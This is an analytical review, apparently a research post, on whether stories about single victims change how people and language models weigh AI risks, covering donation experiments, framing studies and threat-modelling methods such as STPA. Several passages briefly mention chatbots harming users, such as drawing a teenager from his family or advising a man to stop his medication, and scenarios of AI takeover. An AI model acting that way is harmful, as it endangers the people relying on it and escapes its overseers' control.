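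That variation may be the most useful result. Even if the average effect is near zero, some stories can still raise money. Others may reduce giving, and there may be no reliable way to tell in advance which will do which. The experiments are also weak evidence about Jessica McClure's case, because a paragraph and five dollars don't reproduce a rescue shown on live television over more than two days. Her family received $700,000, while the families of many other children in trouble that year received nothing.

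### Does compassion shrink as the numbers grow?

Slovic has argued that people become numb as the number of victims rises. In 2014, he, Daniel Västfjäll and others found that people reported less positive feeling about helping two children than one, and even less about helping eight. Activity in the muscles people use to smile fell too. Researchers call this decline *compassion fade*. If it is general, it makes drawing attention to catastrophes harder.

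Other results contradict it. Majumder and colleagues list one study in which people felt more compassion for eight children than for one, and another in which people gave more help to three adults than to one. In *Compassion for all*, Meier studied real donations on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe and found that campaigns raised more when they appeared to benefit a larger group. He controlled for each campaign's category and description, but larger groups may have raised more partly because they had more friends to share the campaign.

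Meier thinks it matters that GoFundMe shows visitors several campaigns at once. Someone who sees only one appeal has nothing to compare it with, so eight children may seem about as deserving as one. When an appeal for one child and an appeal for eight are on the same page, the difference in numbers is obvious.

Still, even if people don't give less to a group than to one victim, they can give far too little. Majumder and colleagues' participants offered nearly the same for eight children as for one, although the drug cost $500,000 in either case. They gave about 34 cents per identified child in the group, against $2.75 for the child alone. The cap on donations may explain part of this, but for someone trying to raise concern about a catastrophe, the result suggests a bigger problem than any preference for named victims, because people might be concerned about both one death and a million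 deaths yet hardly distinguish between them.

### Language models and the missing human effect

Organisations could ask AI systems to sort through hazards, so it matters whether those systems favour identified victims. In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) ran versions of these experiments on 16 language models, with 51,955 trials in total. The most quoted result comes from the first experiment alone, which had 3,726 trials. The models could donate up to $5, and gave an average of $4.06 to identified victims and $3.79 to statistical ones. The gap was a little over a fifth of the typical spread in donations (*Cohen's d* = 0.22).

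The models differed far more from one another than that average suggests. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 gave $4.36 to identified victims and $3.18 to statistical ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave less to identified victims ($3.27) than to statistical ones ($3.95), and so did the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, by a smaller margin. Two models gave the full $5 almost regardless of what they read.

Some of these results depended on the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choice of words is. GPT-5.2 favoured identified victims at the lowest setting and statistical victims at a higher one. Temperature also makes the average effect less reliable. When Raiyan splits the first experiment by temperature, the effect is 0.24 in 876 trials and 0.10 in the other 2,850. Weighted by the number of trials, the average is about 0.13 instead of 0.22.

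Raiyan calls the human effect "one of the most robust findings in moral psychology and behavioral economics". Maier and colleagues' results, which Raiyan's own literature review discusses, show that this is wrong. Raiyan compares the models with Lee and Feeley's human average and concludes that they show about twice the human bias, which they learned from human writing. But if the true human average is near zero, many models have a bias that people on average do not. The models may have learned it from the way charities write appeals, or from psychologists' descriptions of how people are supposed to behave.

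In all nine later experiments, Raiyan told the models that they were participants in a behavioural economics study and should answer as a person would. Rokia appears in much of the material, and the original study is famous, so it is hard to rule out that the models were reproducing the textbook result.

When Raiyan asked the models to think step by step about the situation and the best use of the money, the gap between identified and statistical victims grew from 0.15 to 0.41. It disappeared only when Raiyan told them to reason about lives saved per dollar. So asking a model to reason more carefully may not make it treat the two kinds of victims more equally.

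Suppose a safety team asks a model to score 200 AI hazards from 0 to 10, one at a time. One entry describes Tom, who dies after a hospital's AI tool misreads his dose. Another estimates that the same fault would kill forty patients a year across the country. If models scored hazards the way they treated donations, Kimi K2.5 might rank Tom's death above the forty, and GPT-5.2 might do the reverse. A team using either model would not know that the wording had affected the scores. It could check by scoring each hazard with and without a named victim, keeping the facts the same, and comparing the results.

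Comparing hazards side by side might help, though perhaps not enough. When the models Raiyan tested had to divide $5 between Rokia and a general fund for the food crisis, they gave her $2.47 and the fund $1.28. Raiyan measured donations, not hazard scores, on models available in March and April 2026, so a team would need to test whatever model it uses itself.

### What this means for a threat model

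Nearly all of these experiments measure sympathy or giving, so neither the effect nor its failure to replicate is much evidence about whether analysts notice more when they start from an individual victim.

Jenni and Loewenstein's work comes closest to ranking, since their participants judged the priority of safety measures. If people do care more about saving a large share of a group, how an analyst defines the group could change a hazard's rank. Suppose a diagnostic tool would kill 20 people a year, all with the same rare disease. The analyst could report 20 deaths among 25 patients with the disease, or 20 among two million users. An analyst who starts from one of those patients is more likely to choose the first description. In an extinction scenario everyone dies, so the deaths can't be presented as a small share of a larger group. On this account, people should care about extinction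 a great deal once they believe it could happen.

Lake reports that a fundraising technique called *unit asking* holds up in replications. A fundraiser first asks donors to consider helping one person, then asks how many they want to help. An analyst could use the same order, working out what a failure would do to one patient before estimating how many patients it would reach. That might make the total easier to grasp, but nobody in these studies used it to rank risks.

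## Do stories about one victim change which AI risks the public worries about, and whom it blames?

A story about one victim probably makes people slightly more worried about AI. Few researchers have studied whether it changes which AI risks people worry about most, and they have found little sign that it does. Its effect on blame varies from study to study and seems to depend on how much the story explains about the victim's surroundings.

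### The same AI risk with one victim or many

The most direct test is an experiment that Tabi Ward led for her honours thesis. It measured concern rather than donations, which can't settle the question because people can worry about a technology without giving money. Her team wrote short stories about AI risks such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. Each risk had two versions, one about an individual victim and one that gave statistics on the size of the problem. The team drafted the stories with ChatGPT, then edited them to keep things like length and tone the same. They recruited 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia, asked how concerned they were about AI risks, gave each person one story, and asked again.

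Concern rose whichever story people read, but *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports that it ended up 0.06 higher after stories about individual victims (*p* = 0.016). If that figure is in points on the concern scale, as is usual in this kind of analysis, it is equivalent to six readers in every hundred answering one point higher and the rest answering the same. The data would fit a true difference of about 0.01 to 0.11 points. The effect is probably real, but it is very small for a result that the paper turns into advice about how to communicate.

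The team's explanation is that readers found the individual stories more vivid. One chart caption in the post contradicts this, describing the stories with identifiable victims as *less* vivid, but the team's analysis supports the main text. The team coded individual stories as 1 and statistical stories as 2, and found that going from 1 to 2 lowers concern by 0.04 through vividness. This makes sense if the statistical stories were less vivid and vividness raises concern. If the caption were right, vividness would have to lower concern, which is hard to believe. The caption also uses different codes, 0 and 1, so somebody probably swapped the labels.

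Vividness therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the effect. Ward's team says it accounts for all of it because the remaining 0.02 was not statistically significant, but an experiment of this size would be unlikely to detect so small a remainder. Participants also rated the stories' vividness themselves, so fear might have made a story seem vivid rather than the reverse. When Jenni and Loewenstein varied vividness directly, in their pairs of accidents, it made no clear difference. Ward's team also tested whether individual stories changed how controllable the risks felt, and found that this contributed almost nothing to the effect.

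The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. The other stories came from news reports, but this one was hypothetical and set in the future. This suggests that a victim doesn't have to be real to worry readers, which is encouraging for people who want to warn about catastrophes. But the story may also have been compelling because a nerve agent is far deadlier than a biased camera, and because people feared chemical weapons long before AI could help design them.

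A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* doubted that the advice applies to existential risk, because specific scenarios seem to backfire there. That could happen if readers who find one detail of an AI takeover story far-fetched dismiss the whole story. Readers have little reason to doubt the details of a true story about facial recognition, so this problem would rarely show up with stories taken from the news.

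Ward's team measured how concerned people were but did not ask them to rank one AI risk against another. If a story about a woman arrested because of a facial recognition error made readers a little more worried about every use of AI, the team would record more concern even though the readers' ranking of the risks had not changed. To detect a change in ranking, the team could have asked each person to divide 100 points among the risks before and after reading.

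### Jobs, children and extinction

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports an October 2025 test that did make people choose, though between messages rather than risks. The researchers want the public to press for stronger rules on AI, and wanted to know which messages would get people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and showed them four at a time to 1,063 Americans. Each person picked the most and least compelling of the four, and did this 15 times. A message scored well if people often picked it as the most compelling and rarely as the least.

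Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. Those about inequality and mental health did badly, and those about existential risk did worst.

One of the mental health messages was a very short story in which an AI was a good therapist until it made the speaker "doubt what's even real anymore". It scored so badly that it lowered the average for its theme. The other two averaged about zero, meaning people picked them as the best about as often as the worst.

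These results don't show whether focusing on an individual victim makes a message more or less effective, because the test didn't compare two messages about the same hazard, one with a victim and one with a number, as Ward's team did. A message about jobs differs from a message about extinction in its subject, how likely the harm seems, how soon it might come, and whether the reader knows anyone it has already happened to. The speaker in the therapist message is unnamed and describes an experience that few readers will have had. Any of these things could explain why that message failed.

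Trippenbach and colleagues report that a message's theme mattered more in the test than how it was presented. They think people respond to harms they can relate to their own lives, and that extinction messages also fail because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. They acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that any of this applies to AI.

Closeness to daily life explains some of the results better than others. Americans aged 65 and over, especially those with adult children, responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, although few people that age still work. They may have been thinking of their children and grandchildren. People without children ranked the children theme second. So the harm may not need to threaten the reader, as long as the reader can picture it happening to somebody. Messages about weapons of mass destruction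 also did better than messages about existential risk, although both involve deaths on a huge scale, perhaps because people already know what these weapons do.

Focus groups run by the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, give another reason to be careful with the result about jobs. Participants cared a lot about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and tended to think it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. That doesn't fit well with a test in which messages about jobs were the best at making people say they would take political action. What people say they will do may differ from what they do. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on how the presentation of a political issue changes people's responses, and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions but negligible effects on behaviour.

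Trippenbach and colleagues use Google searches to study behaviour outside a survey. Well-known warnings about extinction did little to make people look up "AI regulation". Searches for it stayed near zero until late August 2025, when Adam Raine's suicide was in the news, and then rose together with searches for "AI suicide". This is better evidence that a real victim's story influences people than anything in the message test. But his death also led to a lawsuit, which gives people a reason to look up regulation whether or not the story moves them. Trippenbach and colleagues also warn that search patterns are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting political activity.

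### Does worry about one person push out worry about everyone?

Some people who worry about extinction think stories about individual victims could do another kind of harm. They argue that a catastrophe with unknown effects is hard to think about, so people replace it with something they can picture, such as one person in trouble. Someone who hears that AI might kill everyone may start wondering how they would prefer to die, and never consider how their own actions could affect others. If this is right, stories about individuals could make people more worried about AI overall but lead them to rank catastrophes lower among AI risks.

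Critics of extinction warnings make the opposite complaint, that these warnings distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this complaint in three 2024 experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read headlines about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a fourth read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

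The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. "Significant" means the change remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of effects they tested. Not every experiment included every question.

| What people rated | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28, significant | – | +0.25, significant |
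| AI's capability to cause present harms (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | – | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of present harms (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of present harms (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, though in June this increase was clear only on the five-point scale, not on a ten-point version of the same question. The only sign of distraction, the drop of 0.42 in May, didn't recur in a larger experiment a month later. The drop wasn't trivial, and it may have happened because a biased hiring tool can seem minor to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

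Reading about existential threats hardly changed people's priorities. They still rated AI as more capable of causing, and more likely to cause, present harms than existential ones. In June, the headlines raised the capability rating by 0.25 for existential harm and 0.12 for present harms on a five-point scale, which narrowed the gap by about an eighth of a point. Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank the risks in the earlier experiments, but the published article focuses on the ratings.

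*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the result, concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That seems right about what individual people report. But a participant can rate both extinction and job losses nine out of ten, whereas a committee with one free afternoon for AI has to pick a subject. Ratings don't measure what people would drop if they had to drop something, or whether institutions get distracted.

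The experiments are a much weaker test of the argument that stories about single victims crowd out concern about catastrophes. A better test would measure whether people worry less about extinction after reading about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read about present harms, but their article discusses only the effects of the existential headlines. Their data are public, so someone could check whether that group became less worried about extinction. Even that would not fully test the argument, because the headlines described harms to society rather than to one person. The argument is plausible, but so far there is almost no direct evidence for or against it.

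It also assumes that victims are vivid and catastrophes are abstract, which isn't always true. One specialist interviewed in *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that books by Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom contain "wonderful stories" about superintelligence. The specialist thought these stories made the subject easy to talk about, but that this didn't make it the greatest risk. Here the catastrophe is vivid, and it may be crowding out duller harms to real people. Ward's nerve agent story had both a single victim and a weapon of mass destruction, and both were vivid.

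If vividness attracts attention, gradual disempowerment will be hard to draw attention to, whichever side is right. Denise, the invented claims handler, lives too comfortably to make a good victim, and her union's loss of leverage isn't dramatic enough for a disaster story. Job loss may be the exception, since it is the one step in her story that people already worry about.

### Whom people blame after one case

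A story can also change what people want done by changing whom they hold responsible. Researchers who study news distinguish *episodic* reports, which cover one case or event, from *thematic* reports, which cover the wider pattern. A report about the patient who waited forty minutes for a nurse is episodic, and a report about staffing at 130 hospitals is thematic.

In 1991 the political scientist Shanto Iyengar argued that episodic news, which covers particular cases, leads audiences to blame individuals for social problems, while thematic news, which covers the wider context, leads them to blame society. If so, starting from one person could backfire. Readers of a story about a man whose chatbot encouraged his delusions might decide that he should have known better. Twardawski, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Role of just-world beliefs, victim identifiability, and the salience of an alternative*,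 note that the tendency to blame innocent victims is associated with a belief that people get what they deserve.

Some later experiments on childhood obesity supported Iyengar. In two from 2013, people who read about an individual case were less supportive of policies against obesity than people who read about the problem in general, partly because they blamed the child more. Skurka, Niederdeppe and Winett (2020) review this work in *There's More to the Story* and add their own experiment, which had a different result.

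In one experiment, some of the 1,975 American participants read a story about Cynthia, a mother in Philadelphia who struggles to find healthy food for her daughter. Others read about whole neighbourhoods with the same difficulty, and a control group read nothing. Both stories described the fast food, the missing grocery shops and the constant advertising, then explained how local organisations had helped to bring in supermarkets and farmers' markets. On a seven-point scale, support for policies such as a ban on advertising junk food to children averaged 5.22 after Cynthia's story, 5.13 after the neighbourhood story and 4.92 with no story. The small difference in support between the two story groups could easily be due to chance.

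Readers of Cynthia's story thought slightly more about causes outside her control, although Skurka and colleagues had expected the opposite. In hindsight, the researchers suspect this was because the story described the shops and advertisements that limited her choices. This explanation fits an earlier experiment, in which readers of a story about one person thought more about outside causes, and argued against them less, when the story came with a map of areas without good food shops. So adding data to a personal story can help explain a problem, even if statistics make people less generous to the person in it, as in the Rokia experiment.

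Personal stories may have competing effects that cancel out. Cynthia's readers identified with her and felt more warmth towards her, and these feelings were associated with more support for the policies. But once Skurka and colleagues accounted for those feelings, her story produced slightly less support than the neighbourhood story, for reasons they did not measure. If those reasons were known, a writer might be able to keep the warmth and avoid whatever reduced support.

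News about the economic crisis in the Netherlands seems to have had nearly the opposite effect to the one Iyengar described. Boukes (2022), in *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility*, compared the content of Dutch crisis coverage with the answers of 3,270 people in a panel survey. Episodic news, which tells stories about individuals, made people less inclined to blame individual citizens for the crisis, while thematic news made no difference. Episodic news also reduced blame of politicians and thematic news increased it, but mainly among people with right-wing economic views.

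Boukes studied news that people had chosen to follow, which is more realistic than having them read a single article in a laboratory. But people who choose personal stories may differ from other people in ways that also affect whom they blame.

A third pattern appeared in *Catch me if you can* (2024), an animal welfare experiment in which researchers in Bremen tracked the eyes of 143 students as they read an article about farm animals. Everyone read the same text, with one of two kinds of photograph. Students who saw the episodic photograph looked at it for about three seconds longer than the others looked at theirs. They also held both individuals and politicians more responsible, by about half a point each on a five-point scale, and gave more support to stricter protection for animals.

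The episodic photograph showed people doing something to help animals, while the thematic one showed farm animals in the conditions they live in. The animals, who are the victims, were therefore in the thematic photograph, which also aroused stronger emotions. This makes the experiment better evidence about pictures of action than about pictures of victims, so it supports the use of individual cases less than it first appears to. Without a control group, it also can't show whether the episodic photograph raised support or the thematic one lowered it.

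Other results also conflict. The same paper mentions an experiment on climate change in which thematic coverage won more support for policy, and one on US Social Security in which episodic coverage did. With results this mixed, we can't assume that a story about one person will make people blame that person. The obesity experiments suggest that readers use whatever causes a story gives them. If it gives them only a person and an outcome, they may supply a cause themselves, most likely the person. This is a guess from a few experiments, in most of which people answered questions minutes after reading.

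### A product fix for a structural cause

None of these studies was about AI, and in stories about AI, people can also blame the AI itself. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, found that describing an AI as the one acting affects how much responsibility people assign to it and to its makers. According to Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, even an ordinary verb like "say" can encourage readers to treat a chatbot as an intentional speaker. A reporter could write that a chatbot told a man to stop taking his pills, or that a company released a chatbot that gives such advice. Both could describe the same event, but only the second mentions anyone who could have decided otherwise.

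People who read a story about one victim may also read about AI's wider effects. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* most often discussed generative AI's effects on society and the economy. Amsalem and Zoizner found only small effects in the more realistic experiments, where people saw competing presentations of an issue. Still, an article about the economy can open with one laid-off worker, so the subjects a newspaper covers don't show how often it uses individuals' stories to cover them.

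Suppose a newspaper profiles Denise in the week she loses her job. One reader might think she should have retrained, which is how people in the Seismic Foundation's focus groups thought about themselves. Another might blame her employer and switch insurers. Neither response addresses the competition that pushes every insurer to replace its staff. If the reporter added one sentence saying that three rival firms had cut the same jobs that year, readers would have a reason to look beyond her employer.

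A product fix is sometimes the right answer. If facial recognition software misidentifies a woman because its makers trained it on too few faces like hers, better training data may solve much of the problem, and the story of her arrest makes that fix easy to see. A chatbot that draws a lonely teenager away from his family is harder to fix. The company can add a warning or a link to a helpline, but if it makes money from the time people spend talking to the chatbot, it and its competitors will still have a reason to make their next versions hard to stop using. One way to tell these cases apart is to ask whether a rival with the same customers and investors would have built much the same thing, but the victim's story usually won't include that information.

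Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about chatbots and suicide can lead to broader rules, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, liability for companies and protection for whistleblowers. They warn that campaigns could instead end with age limits or parental controls, which might calm the public without giving governments more capacity to regulate AI.

Even the broader rules would help more with some catastrophes than with others. Tests and audits might catch a dangerous model before its makers relied on it, and a whistleblower might expose one, as in *AI 2027*. The rules would do much less about gradual disempowerment, which doesn't require any AI system to misbehave. If public concern began with one teenager's death, people could end up better protected against an AI takeover, which they say is unlikely. They might still have very little protection against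 losing their bargaining power at work, although jobs are the subject they respond to most.

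## Do analysts find different harms when they start from a person?

Few studies have tested whether starting from a person helps analysts find harms, rather than react to harms already found, as newspaper readers do. In one experiment, people who read short stories about patients named a wider range of harms than people who read none. In a comparison of security methods, teams that started from an imagined attacker got more consistent results than other teams but identified a narrower range of threats. Neither study tested starting from a whole society.

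### Stories about patients and healthcare AI

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI*, randomly assigned 45 people, mostly students and professionals in computing, to three groups of 15. All participants had a short tutorial on model cards, in which developers describe what an AI model is for and how it might fail. Participants then filled in part of a card, describing at least two good uses of an AI system and two bad ones.

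The control group went straight from the tutorial to the card. The story group first read two stories about a health tool, one where it helped and one where it did harm. The discussion group discussed such stories for about 15 minutes with a chatbot moderator and two chatbots that played experts, such as a doctor and an engineer.

Zhao and colleagues sorted the harms people described into 17 types. The table combines some of them.

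| Harm | Control | Stories | Stories and discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse health or well-being | 20 | 18 | 11 |
| Poorer service or a lost benefit | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Loss of privacy | 14 | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to social groups, such as stereotyping | 2 | 12 | 12 |
| All other types | 11 | 15 | 27 |
| Total mentions | 62 | 69 | 68 |
| Types mentioned, out of 17 | 7 | 10 | 17 |
| Shannon entropy | 2.33 | 2.93 | 3.70 |

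*Shannon entropy* measures how evenly the mentions are spread. If *p* is the share of mentions that one type of harm receives, the entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

summed over all the types. Suppose a group mentions eight harms. If all eight are about privacy, the entropy is 0. If four are about privacy and four about injury, it is 1, and if the eight are split equally among four types, it is 2. Six mentions of privacy, one of injury and one of bias give only 1.06, because a type that hardly anyone mentions adds little. Each extra point is equivalent to doubling the number of equally common types. The control group's answers were therefore about as varied as an even spread over five types, the story group's over between seven and eight, and the discussion group's over thirteen.

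Zhao and colleagues report test statistics in the hundreds for these differences, which is implausible with 45 people. Their tests probably treated each computer-generated resample of the answers as new data. Even so, the difference between the control and story groups is probably not due to chance. It is about three and a half times its standard error if every mention counts as a separate observation, although this overstates the certainty because each person made several mentions.

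The stories did centre on a person. In one, a student called Jordan Lee, who has been hiding suicidal thoughts behind a smile, has a video appointment with a therapist. A tool called MoodCapture rates her as low risk because her face looks calm, so the therapist skips the questions about suicide and gives her advice on managing her time.

But the harm was chosen before Jordan's story was written. A language model first listed the tool's purpose, the people involved, the potential harm and how it would come about. A model then acted out the scene and turned it into a story. The instructions also asked for certain kinds of harm, including stereotyped predictions, neglect of people's cultures and violations of privacy. Participants who read such a story and then wrote about stereotyping may have remembered it from the story rather than thought of it themselves.

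Cultural and political harms came up only in the discussion group, which counts against the idea that personal stories hide harms to society. But there were only two mentions of cultural harm and one of political harm, and the two people who coded the answers agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa was 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), so other coders might have recorded none. Mentions of harm to social groups are better evidence, because they made up 3% of the total in the control group and 17% in the story group, which had no discussion. Even if readers were repeating what they had read, a story about one patient had conveyed a harm to a whole group.

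The stories don't seem to have led anyone to mention environmental damage or large economic effects, such as job losses from automation in healthcare. Both are on the paper's full list of harms, but neither appears in the results.

The effect of the stories is hard to separate from that of the discussion. Entropy rose by 0.60 with stories and by another 0.77 with discussion. But both groups that got stories also saw five extra slides about using stories to think about harm. The discussion group had more time, heard several professional viewpoints, and could use hints about problems such as bias and misuse. No group had a discussion without a story, so discussing the tool without a patient's story might have worked just as well.

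No group in the experiment read about a hospital network or a population of patients, which is the bigger gap for a comparison between people and systems. The experiment compares starting from a person with getting no extra material. An equally detailed account of how a tool spreads through a health service might have broadened people's answers as much, or led them to the economic harms that everyone missed.

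Zhao and colleagues also ran the study on 150 simulated participants, and the entropy rose in the same order. Simulated members of the discussion group mentioned cultural harms 34 times, while the others never did. But the discussion group's training material included experts debating cultural bias, so this adds little to the evidence from real people.

A broader list of harms isn't necessarily a better one. Zhao and colleagues chose to measure variety, not whether the harms were correct or severe, and they did not ask anyone to rank the harms. The total number of mentions barely changed, so people seem to have partly replaced familiar harms with unusual ones. For example, one tool in the study listens continuously to older people with dementia. If its worst harm is loss of privacy, an analyst would not want a method that makes people mention privacy less.

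The participants were also not professional risk analysts, and none of the categories covered catastrophes. The study gives a reason to try using stories to look for overlooked harms, but no evidence that stories would uncover a route to human extinction or permanent disempowerment.

### What people foresee from one use of AI

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) tested how much people can work out from a situation alone in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. They surveyed 960 Americans about a fictional chatbot called Waso. Each person read one of 24 scenarios, such as asking Waso for a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy. About half also read what went wrong, for example that Waso suggested a recipe containing nuts. The others had to imagine a failure. Everyone then described a possible consequence.

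People tended to name the same consequences whether or not they knew about the failure. In the allergy scenario, they usually named bodily injury. In another scenario, Waso wrongly told someone writing a trivia quiz that no African country begins with K, and people worried about spreading false beliefs. Li and colleagues classified both as failures of common sense, so the difference in consequences came from the situation rather than the type of fault. Only about 20 people read each version, but the result makes sense, because someone who knows about the allergy can see what a mistake could do without knowing much about how the software works.

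They were much worse at identifying causes. When people were asked to imagine a failure, 28% thought of poor output and 27% of made-up information. They rarely thought of malicious use or of how companies collect data to train AI, although Li and colleagues had written scenarios to illustrate both. In most scenarios, readers imagined themselves using Waso, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may have discouraged them from seeing users as a source of harm. Analysts who start from a person therefore also have to choose that person's role, and a chatbot's user is badly placed to notice what happened before its release.

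Before people read a scenario, the survey also asked them about generative AI's impact in general. They mentioned mostly social harms, with 13% bringing up job losses and 10% a loss of creativity or critical thinking. Another 12% mentioned the environment. Their answers changed after they read a scenario, when they brought up injuries, financial losses, legal trouble and punishment at school or work. None of the other studies comes as close to asking the same people both kinds of question.

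Li and colleagues conclude that people are aware of more kinds of risk than earlier surveys suggested. Part of the extra variety is automatic, however, because 24 scenarios on topics from dinner to divorce will produce varied answers even if each reader thinks of only one harm. People mentioned social harms most often before they saw a scenario, and those harms matter most in gradual disempowerment. An analyst who collected only scenarios about individual users could therefore end up with a longer list of harms with less about jobs.

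### Starting from an attacker

Security engineers have compared starting points more directly. Suppose a hospital wants to protect its appointment system. An analyst who starts from the system draws how data moves between patients' phones, the booking software and the medical records, then asks what could go wrong at each point. An analyst who starts from an asset picks something valuable, such as the records, and asks how someone could get at it. An analyst who starts from an attacker might imagine a receptionist the hospital has just sacked, and ask what she wants and which passwords she still knows.

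STRIDE, the checklist of attack types, usually starts from the system. *Persona non Grata* starts from attackers, whom Mead, Shull and colleagues (2020) describe in *Hybrid Threat Modeling Method* as typical users who behave in unwanted and possibly malicious ways. A third method, *Security Cards*, uses a deck of cards to start a brainstorm. Some cards cover attackers' motives, resources and methods, and others cover the human impact of an attack.

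The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, compared the three with more than 250 people, from beginners to professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to an aircraft maintenance program or a drone system, then learned another method and applied it to the other system. Mead (2018), in *Adventures in Threat Modeling*, reports these results:

| Method | Starting point | Teams compared | Result |
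|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Parts of the system and the data moving between them | 13 | Great variation between teams |
| Security Cards | Prompts about attackers and human impact | 23 | Most types of threat found, with substantial variation between teams |
| Persona non Grata | An imagined misuser | 17 | Narrowest focus, but the most consistent between teams |

None of the methods led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. The researchers also compared each team's threats with those identified by professionals, and teams using some methods never found certain types. Some methods produced many threats that weren't on the professionals' list. Mead notes that these might have been false alarms or real but unusual threats. The unusual harms in the healthcare study are hard to judge for the same reason.

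The comparison was somewhat unfair to STRIDE, which works best with a detailed diagram of the system, because the researchers were interested in the early stages of design. But it does suggest a trade-off, since teams that imagine the same angry ex-employee will probably find much the same threats and miss the same ones.

This seems to conflict with the healthcare experiment, in which stories about individuals made answers more varied. One explanation is that the healthcare control group had no special method, while every team in the security study had one. Another is that Zhao and colleagues combined the answers of people who had read about different tools and patients. Imagining one person may narrow an analyst's attention, even if imagining a dozen very different people would widen it. Mead's team similarly had 108 students invent people who might misuse a drone system, then merged the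 results. The characters included a vengeful engineer, a bored pilot and an angry activist.

In Persona non Grata, the person causes the harm instead of suffering it, so the study is evidence about starting from a person, though not from a victim. Mead's example is Mike, who installs radio-controlled sewage equipment for a contractor. When the local authority turns him down for a job, he steals equipment, switches off the alarms and releases raw sewage into parks and rivers. His story closely follows a real case from Queensland in 2000. It shows that an analyst can get from one man's grievance to damage across a whole district, but the residents have no part in the analysis. An analyst who started from a resident would find the same harm, but might take much longer to identify an attacker like Mike.

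The researchers thought combining Security Cards with Persona non Grata would give a more complete and consistent picture. They tried a combined method on a medium-sized project but could not draw general conclusions from it. A later overview by the Software Engineering Institute describes twelve methods and recommends none over the others. Mead (2021), in *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning*, also reports that no single method is best.

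### Starting from an unacceptable loss

Safety engineers have a method that can begin with harm to a person and still reach causes in the system. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, or STPA, treats safety as the result of how people, machines and organisations control one another. An accident can happen even when every part works as its makers intended, for example if a doctor misunderstands an accurate alarm. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, adapted STPA to AI and applied it to three systems. One was a Dutch tool, still in development, that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies before they would otherwise suspect it. The analysis has four steps:

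1. **List the losses to prevent.** For the sepsis tool, these include a baby's death or injury, wasted time, damage to a doctor's reputation and loss of patients' privacy. The analyst also lists the conditions that could lead to these losses, such as a model that performs too poorly, and decides which parts of the process to include.
2. **Draw who controls what.** One team chooses the data, another builds the model, and a doctor decides on treatment. Arrows show each instruction going down and the information coming back up. If the hospital requires doctors to follow the alarm, the tool in effect controls the doctor.
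3. **Find the unsafe actions.** The analyst asks what would happen if each action were missing, wrong, too early or too late. The tool might raise a false alarm, or the data team might choose the wrong clinical measurements.
4. **Ask why those actions would happen.** Perhaps the developers have no contact with the people who collected the data, the doctor doesn't understand what set off the alarm, or an update has changed the model faster than anyone has changed its safety checks.

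The baby in this analysis could be any premature baby in the hospital. Yet starting from that baby's death leads the analyst to hospital rules and to two teams that don't talk to each other. The parents and even a nurse might never have heard of them. This makes STPA a good answer to the worry that person-first models cover only the person's immediate surroundings. Rismani and colleagues also allow for losses beyond death and injury, such as a patient's loss of comfort or autonomy when using an automatic insulin pump.

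The evidence shows that the method is workable. The lead author carried out all three analyses, then checked the hazards against published research and with experts. But nobody analysed the same systems in another way, so the evidence doesn't show that this method finds more than others would. The method also takes a lot of work. For the insulin pump, the lead author met researchers every month for eight months.

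STPA has two further limits as a way of finding catastrophes. Analysts apply it within boundaries where designers, users or automated systems have some control, so an analyst who draws the boundary around one company will leave out the competition that pushes every company to automate. They will also miss any loss that nobody lists.

In the case of Denise, the invented claims handler, the method could reveal a loss before she felt it, but an analyst would have to list that loss first. Suppose the analyst lists "staff can no longer refuse their employer's terms". The diagram includes strikes as one way for staff to control their employer, so the analyst could see that control fail in the fourth year. Denise would be unlikely to suggest this loss, because she was still comfortable then.

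### The cost of a vivid scenario

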